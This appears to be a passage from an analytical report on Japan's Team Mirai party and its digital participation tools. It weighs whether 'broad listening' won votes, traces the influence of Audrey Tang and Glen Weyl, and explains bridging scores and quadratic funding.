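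Adoption by the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which governs Japan, would matter much more. After the February election, Anno said that the LDP had agreed to begin using Mirai Gikai and Marumie, a Team Mirai tool that publishes a party's income and spending. The claim rests on Anno's account, and the public cooperation that followed was on a different project, a cross-party study group's proposal of 7 July 2026 to reform the Diet with AI and digital technology. The group complained of large amounts of printed paper and of offices that still depend on telephones and fax machines, and pointed out that by 2019 most OECD countries were already using computers or tablets in both committees and full sittings.

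Seven government and opposition parties backed the plan, and Anno and his colleagues delivered it to the heads of both houses on 24 July. In October the LDP drafted its own proposal to allow tablets in the main chamber. Anno greeted the news on X with "Uooooo", J-CAST News reported in *Takahiro Anno Cheers LDP Tablet Plan* (2026). Tablets would save lawmakers time, and the episode suggests that Anno can work with larger parties. But it is not evidence that the LDP uses either of Team Mirai's tools, and tablets in the chamber would give citizens no new way to influence what happens there.

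Anno told Jiji Press that the LDP has little incentive to make concessions because it holds over two-thirds of the lower house. He was discussing a possible coalition, which he would consider if the LDP asked. His reasoning applies equally well to software that would expose a ruling party's finances or invite comments on bills it already has the votes to pass, so the LDP might be slow to go further.

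### Did listening win votes?

Very few of Team Mirai's voters can have used its tools to talk to the party about its 2026 manifesto. Even if each of the 38,000 questions came from a different person who then voted for the party, those people would make up only about 1 per cent of its voters. On the same assumption, the people who made the 6,000 suggestions would make up less than 0.2 per cent. If listening accounts for Team Mirai's election result, it must have worked mainly through reputation, by attracting people who liked the idea of a party that asks for the public's views.

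Team Mirai's listening tools may have won it votes. Researchers at Waseda University rated the party's 2025 manifesto the best of any party's on criteria including civic participation, clarity, consistency and detail. But they were judging a document, and most voters do not choose a party by comparing manifestos. To measure the effect of listening, researchers would have to ask Team Mirai's voters whether they knew about the tools before the election and whether they would have voted differently without them.

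Several other explanations require fewer assumptions. The tax position set the party apart. When the major parties all promise a cut, voters who think it irresponsible have few parties to choose from, and Team Mirai did not need many of them. If one voter in ten opposed the cut, that group would be 1.5 times the size of the party's entire vote. Consultation may have helped the party explain its position, but Anno could have held the same view without it.

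The party also did well among people who support no party, winning 11 per cent of their proportional votes compared with under 7 per cent of all proportional votes. Its support is strongest among young people in cities. Masahisa Endo, a political scientist whom Schneier and Sanders quote, has found that young Japanese see politics as a contest between reform and the status quo more than between left and right. Team Mirai fielded engineers and entrepreneurs with an average age of 39.5, and promised not to disparage other politicians. All of this could appeal to voters who were tired of the established parties, even if they had never heard of Idobata.

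The competition also mattered. Asia Times described the same election as an overwhelming LDP victory and the collapse of the old left-wing opposition, which sent opposition voters looking for another party. Anno has given broader explanations, telling Jo that many people wanted to believe politics could change and telling foreign correspondents in March that more people wanted solutions instead of ideological confrontation.

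Anno's first campaign had no money for ordinary advertising, but in 2025 the party's headquarters spent 40.96 million yen on advertisements on X, Meta, Yahoo and Google, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Team Mirai Headquarters Spent 186.19 Million Yen* (2026). That was more than a fifth of its total spending for the year, and about 27 yen for each vote the party won that July. A party known for broad listening was therefore also spending a good deal to broadcast its own message, though the figures do not prove that the advertisements worked.

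Team Mirai's proportional vote grew about two and a half times between July 2025 and February 2026. The party used its participation tools in both campaigns, and by the second it also had a seat in the Diet, public funding and a much better-known leader.

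## How Weyl and Tang engaged, and where Japanese practice differs

Tang and Anno spoke before the 2024 campaign began, though they describe the conversation differently. Anno announced his candidacy at a press conference on 6 June, where he said that he had consulted Tang about running and had received warm words and specific advice. He read some of it out, according to the text reproduced in *Takahiro Anno to run for Governor of Tokyo* (2024). Tang liked Anno's combination of broad listening, Japan's My Number identity system and the open-source spirit, and liked that he was telling people "We can change for the better" rather than protesting. Anno, who was 33, added that Tang had first worked in government at the same age.

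Tang wrote after the election that the idea of using AI for broad listening resonated with Anno, who decided to run "after a virtual conversation with me". In a later retelling, Tang left out the conversation and said that Anno read *Plurality* and entered the race. That is possible, but the English edition had been on sale for only seventeen days when Anno announced his candidacy, so he would have had to read it quickly or find the text online earlier.

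The accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since people often ask for advice before they have fully made up their minds. But the plan praised in the words Anno read out already had three parts, which suggests that he came to Tang with a campaign in mind. Only Anno could say whether he would have run without Tang, though Tang's influence on his methods is much better documented. Anno used the term "broad listening" at the launch, and Schneier and Sanders report that he has credited Tang's work in Taiwan with inspiring Team Mirai's idea of digital democracy.

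In slides dated 21 March 2025, Koike announced Tang's appointment as a visiting professor at Tokyo Metropolitan University and a class on reaching consensus with digital tools, open to 200 members of the public. The class was scheduled for 8 May, the day Anno launched Team Mirai. In October Tang gave a keynote at the Diet to an audience that included Anno and his colleagues.

### Weyl's case for Japan

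Weyl's dealings with Anno are harder to trace. According to Plurality Tokyo's *Glen in Japan*, Weyl's first public talk in Japan drew more than a hundred people and included a panel discussion with someone from Shibuya Ward, one of Tokyo's local governments. He and Anno both appeared at the Keio launch in May 2025. Otherwise, Weyl has mostly talked about Anno as an example.

He did so in an interview with CROSS DIG, a video programme from the broadcaster TBS. *Glen+TBS CROSS DIG* is a machine-translated, AI-generated summary of the interview, so it is a better guide to his arguments than to his wording. Weyl gives two reasons for thinking that Japan suits Plurality. First, the Japanese imported democracy and have reinterpreted it freely since, so they should find it easier than others to change its institutions. Second, in Eastern philosophy, as he reads it, a person is part of many layers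 of relationships, which fits the book's picture of society. He hopes that Japan, Taiwan and India can offer a model of democracy that is neither Western nor Chinese.

Weyl's explanation of Taiwan's success makes the first reason less convincing. He attributes much of that success to the island's ambiguous place in the world and its dependence on the technology industry, which pushed it to invent a new kind of state. Japan has had no comparable push. Tang has said that "pressure makes diamonds" in Taiwan and that other countries were slow to adopt these methods because they lacked the pressure, but also that polarisation is now creating it everywhere. The argument from philosophy can also support the opposite conclusion, since Nishio uses a similar picture of Japanese social life to explain why people there keep their opinions to themselves.

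Weyl also wants to change how countries make decisions, whereas Anno's tools leave the voting rules as they are. Weyl calls one person, one vote "primitive", says its only purpose is to transfer power peacefully, and suggests making it easier to pass measures that have support across party lines. A bill backed by both government and opposition might then need a smaller majority than a bill backed by one side. This would give a reason to look for partners to the Liberal Democratic Party, which can now pass bills through the lower house on its own.

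In *Japan can be a beacon of pluralistic innovation and democratic renewal*, published in Nikkei Asia in May 2025, Weyl and Tang argue to an international audience that Japan's "quiet adoption of tech-enabled participation" shows a way forward. They begin with the American retreat from championing liberal democracy, economic realignment and the rise of AI, which they see as together the greatest change in the global order since the Second World War.

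RadicalxChange's *Broad Listening Goes Mainstream in Japan* (2025), a newsletter sent about a week later, goes further, reporting that all the major parties had embraced broad listening and were testing and deploying it "at scale". It names only the LDP and describes no project by any party. Parties may well have been experimenting, but a foundation reporting on the spread of its own ideas needs to give examples, particularly for a claim about every major party.

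### Engineers and the people who never see the tools

Tang was more cautious in an interview with a journalist shortly after the upper house election of July 2025. The journalist asked about the limits of engineers who try to redesign society, with Elon Musk as the extreme case and Anno as a moderate one. Tang replied with the double hermeneutic, an idea from social science. When people learn of an interpretation of their society, they behave differently, so the interpretation no longer quite fits. An engineer can sometimes prove that a program has no bugs, but people work around a social solution and create new problems. The organised campaigns that can distort an opinion map are one example.

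Tang's remedy is to work "with the people, not just for the people". Asked what that would mean for a party like Anno's, Tang pointed to open source, which lets other parties use the same systems and lets people who feel out of place in Anno's urban, technical world copy and change the software. Tang's example was Blacksky, a version of the social network Bluesky that was built around people whose experiences differ from its original developers' and that still exchanges posts with Bluesky. Open source guards against one party controlling the tools, but it helps most where a group already has programmers.

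The journalist, who had never written code, was not satisfied. Many Japanese voters are over 65, will never see these developments and do not know what open source is. The journalist asked how such people could feel that they and the engineers understood each other. The backlash over Anno's asthma inhaler proposal suggested how far apart the two groups could be.

Tang answered with the example of Taiwan, where the most active users of the government's participation platform, Join, are around 17 and around 70 years old. The older users come to back their grandchildren's ideas, such as a ban on plastic straws for takeaway bubble tea, or because they want something themselves, rather than to support open source. An early and popular proposal was to cut the time to file taxes from three hours to three minutes, which appealed to people who found the trip to the tax office painful.

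Older people will evidently use such a system when it offers them something. But the most active 70-year-olds may be a small share of their age group, and Tang gave no figure for the rest. On Join, the responsible minister must also respond to any proposal with 5,000 co-signers. No Japanese party can guarantee that, so pensioners have a better reason to learn Join than to learn Team Mirai's software.

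In posts from the 2024 campaign, which Nishio collected in a diary entry, *日記2024-06-25* (2024), Anno disputes the idea that older people cannot use digital tools. He wrote that viewers in their seventies were commenting on his livestreams and that supporters in their sixties to nineties had tried the AI version of him. One of them praised its logical answer. But these people already supported him, and the journalist was asking about people who had never heard of his tools.

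### Listening to one another

Tang and Anno also mean somewhat different things by broad listening. For Tang, it lets millions of people listen to one another as if only a few were in the conversation. Anno described it at his launch as using technology to make the election a time when people's opinions are heard. His tools mostly carry opinions from many people to one candidate, party or government, with little interaction among the contributors.

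Polis fits Tang's definition, since its participants vote on one another's statements and can do little else. Tang (2025) told the Diet that the absence of a reply button leaves trolls with nothing to do. One way to find statements that appeal across opinion groups is to multiply together the shares of each group that agree:

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

Suppose one group has 900 members and the other has 100. If 95 per cent of the large group and 10 per cent of the small one support a statement, it has 865 supporters but scores only 0.95 × 0.10, or 0.095. A statement that 70 per cent of each group supports has only 700 supporters but scores 0.49. A majority vote would choose the first statement, while Polis would highlight the second, which Tang calls a bridging statement.

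In the Uber dispute, this took three weeks and produced nine such points. One was that Uber could raise prices at busy times but could not undercut metered taxi fares at quiet ones. This point gave something to both sides and became part of the basis for new regulation.

A map made with Talk to the City can't be used to identify such a statement, because it doesn't record what people think of each other's opinions. For example, the Tokyo residents who wanted more tourists and those who complained of crowds might both accept a hotel tax that paid for extra buses in the busiest districts. The tax would appear on the map only if someone suggested it, and a single suggestion would be one dot, with no indication that both groups would vote for it. To find that out, someone has to write the compromise and ask both groups.

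Voting alone does not guarantee a useful answer either. "Tokyo should be safe" would score close to 1 on the formula above but would not help anyone make a decision. Taiwan's better results also depended on people working on the disagreement. In 2017, one petition asked the government to move to Japan's time zone and another asked it to keep the existing one, each with about 8,000 supporters. A half-hour change would have satisfied neither side. Officials talked to both and found that their underlying aim was to express Taiwan's distinct identity. Participants then proposed cheaper ways to do that, including a special work permit for open-source contributors from abroad.

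Japanese volunteers have experimented with the missing step. During Anno's campaign for governor, Nishio was testing Polis with AI-written statements that people could vote for or against, and was still working out which topics gave useful results. For the general election later that year, he and the president of Mielka, a non-profit that runs a voter-information service, used Polis to build a "map of public opinion". According to *Plurality Tokyo Namerakaigi #2*, the map showed where people agreed as well as where they were divided, on subjects such as cutting the sales tax.

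As far as published accounts show, no party or ministry adopted a bridging proposal from either experiment. Team Mirai's interviewer, Idobata and Mirai Gikai have no round in which people with opposing views vote on one another's proposals. Users of X, including those in Japan, write fact-checks called Community Notes. Tang counts these as broad listening because X publishes a note only when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. But the system judges whether a post is misleading and was not made for deciding policy.

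Tang recommended a further stage to the Diet, in which anyone may help set the agenda but a random sample that matches the population works towards the conclusions, because volunteers can skew the result. Taiwan did this when deepfake advertisements used famous people's faces to sell fraudulent investments. The government texted 200,000 random numbers, thousands of people volunteered, and the organisers chose about 400 who matched the country's demographics. They met online in groups of ten with an AI facilitator. Ideas that appealed across the groups went to a full session, where more than 85 per cent agreed on the core measures, including making platforms pay for losses from unsigned scam advertisements. Parliament passed a law within months.

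The sample still came from people who had answered a text message, so it was not perfectly representative. But it gave legislators the verdict of a balanced group that had heard the arguments, which Tokyo's call for opinions could not provide. Tang also advised starting with urgent issues that divide the government, because officials then have a reason to want an answer, whereas Tokyo started by asking about the 2050s.

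### What Anno's team took from Taiwan

In February 2025, after his team had toured Taiwan and met the civic technologists there, Anno reported that use of Join had shrunk. He said Join had lost its high-profile sponsor and its engineering support when Tang left the government. He decided that his own tools must survive without a charismatic leader and run automatically, since a government can easily stop paying human facilitators. He also thought people would tire of taking part unless they could see politicians acting on their input.

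Tang instead credits Join's survival to regulations that require every ministry to have participation officers, who bring public dialogue into the ministry's work. Both accounts may be right, since such a rule can keep a platform open while fewer people use it, but neither comes with usage figures. The two accounts lead to different designs. Tang wants AI to work like a team coach, summarising and keeping time, and said in 2025 that it was still far from "reading the air" as a human facilitator does. Anno's automated tools should cost less and last longer, but it was people who discovered that the time-zone dispute was about identity.

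Team Mirai has not yet passed Anno's test. Schneier and Sanders found that after his election he was still the lead engineer on some of the tools, including the interviewer. Other engineers could keep the software running if he left, but fewer people might use it, because much of the attention the party receives is directed at him.

### Quadratic voting and funding in Japan

RadicalxChange is best known for its quadratic mechanisms, which have made much less progress than broad listening, although supporters have promoted them. Nishio records that one supporter obtained the foundation's permission to translate a handbook covering quadratic voting and funding, hoping that people in public offices and local governments would read it. Weyl proposed quadratic voting in his TBS interview as a way to reduce extremism, and the Keio launch included a session on both mechanisms.

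Experiments have concentrated on quadratic funding. A sponsor provides a pool of money and divides it according to how many people donate to each project as well as how much they give. In a simple version, each project's share is proportional to the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

weight = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

If one person gives ¥10,000 to a project, the project's weight is 10,000. If a hundred people give ¥100 each to another project, it raises the same amount, but its weight is (100 × 10)², or 1,000,000. The second project therefore receives 99 per cent of the pool. A donor who could pose as a hundred people would get the same result, so organisers need a reliable way to check identities.

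Code for Japan began using quadratic funding in July 2024 to distribute grants to civic projects, according to *Code for Japan experiments with Quadratic Funding for grant distribution* (2024). The closest example of government use is a trial in cooperation with Japan's Digital Agency, which Takagi, the founder of Plurality Tokyo, described in *Digital Public Goods QF Experiments in the Government*. Donors paid in yen by credit card instead of in cryptocurrency. Cooperation could mean anything from advice to money, and Takagi's description does not indicate that the agency allocated any of its own budget this way.

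There is no evidence that a Japanese party or government has used quadratic voting or distributed public money by quadratic funding. One likely reason is that broad listening requires politicians to give up less control. Anno can turn down most of the suggestions his tools collect, but he could not accept or refuse allocations made by a formula.

An official can keep that discretion by treating a quadratic vote as advice. In 2023, New York City council member Kristin Richardson Jordan held an advisory quadratic vote among her Harlem constituents on how to spend local funds. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* says this was the first time, to the foundation's knowledge, that an American public official had opened an online quadratic vote to a whole constituency. The vote was meant to show her what her constituents thought of the proposals, and Anno wants the same from his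 tools.
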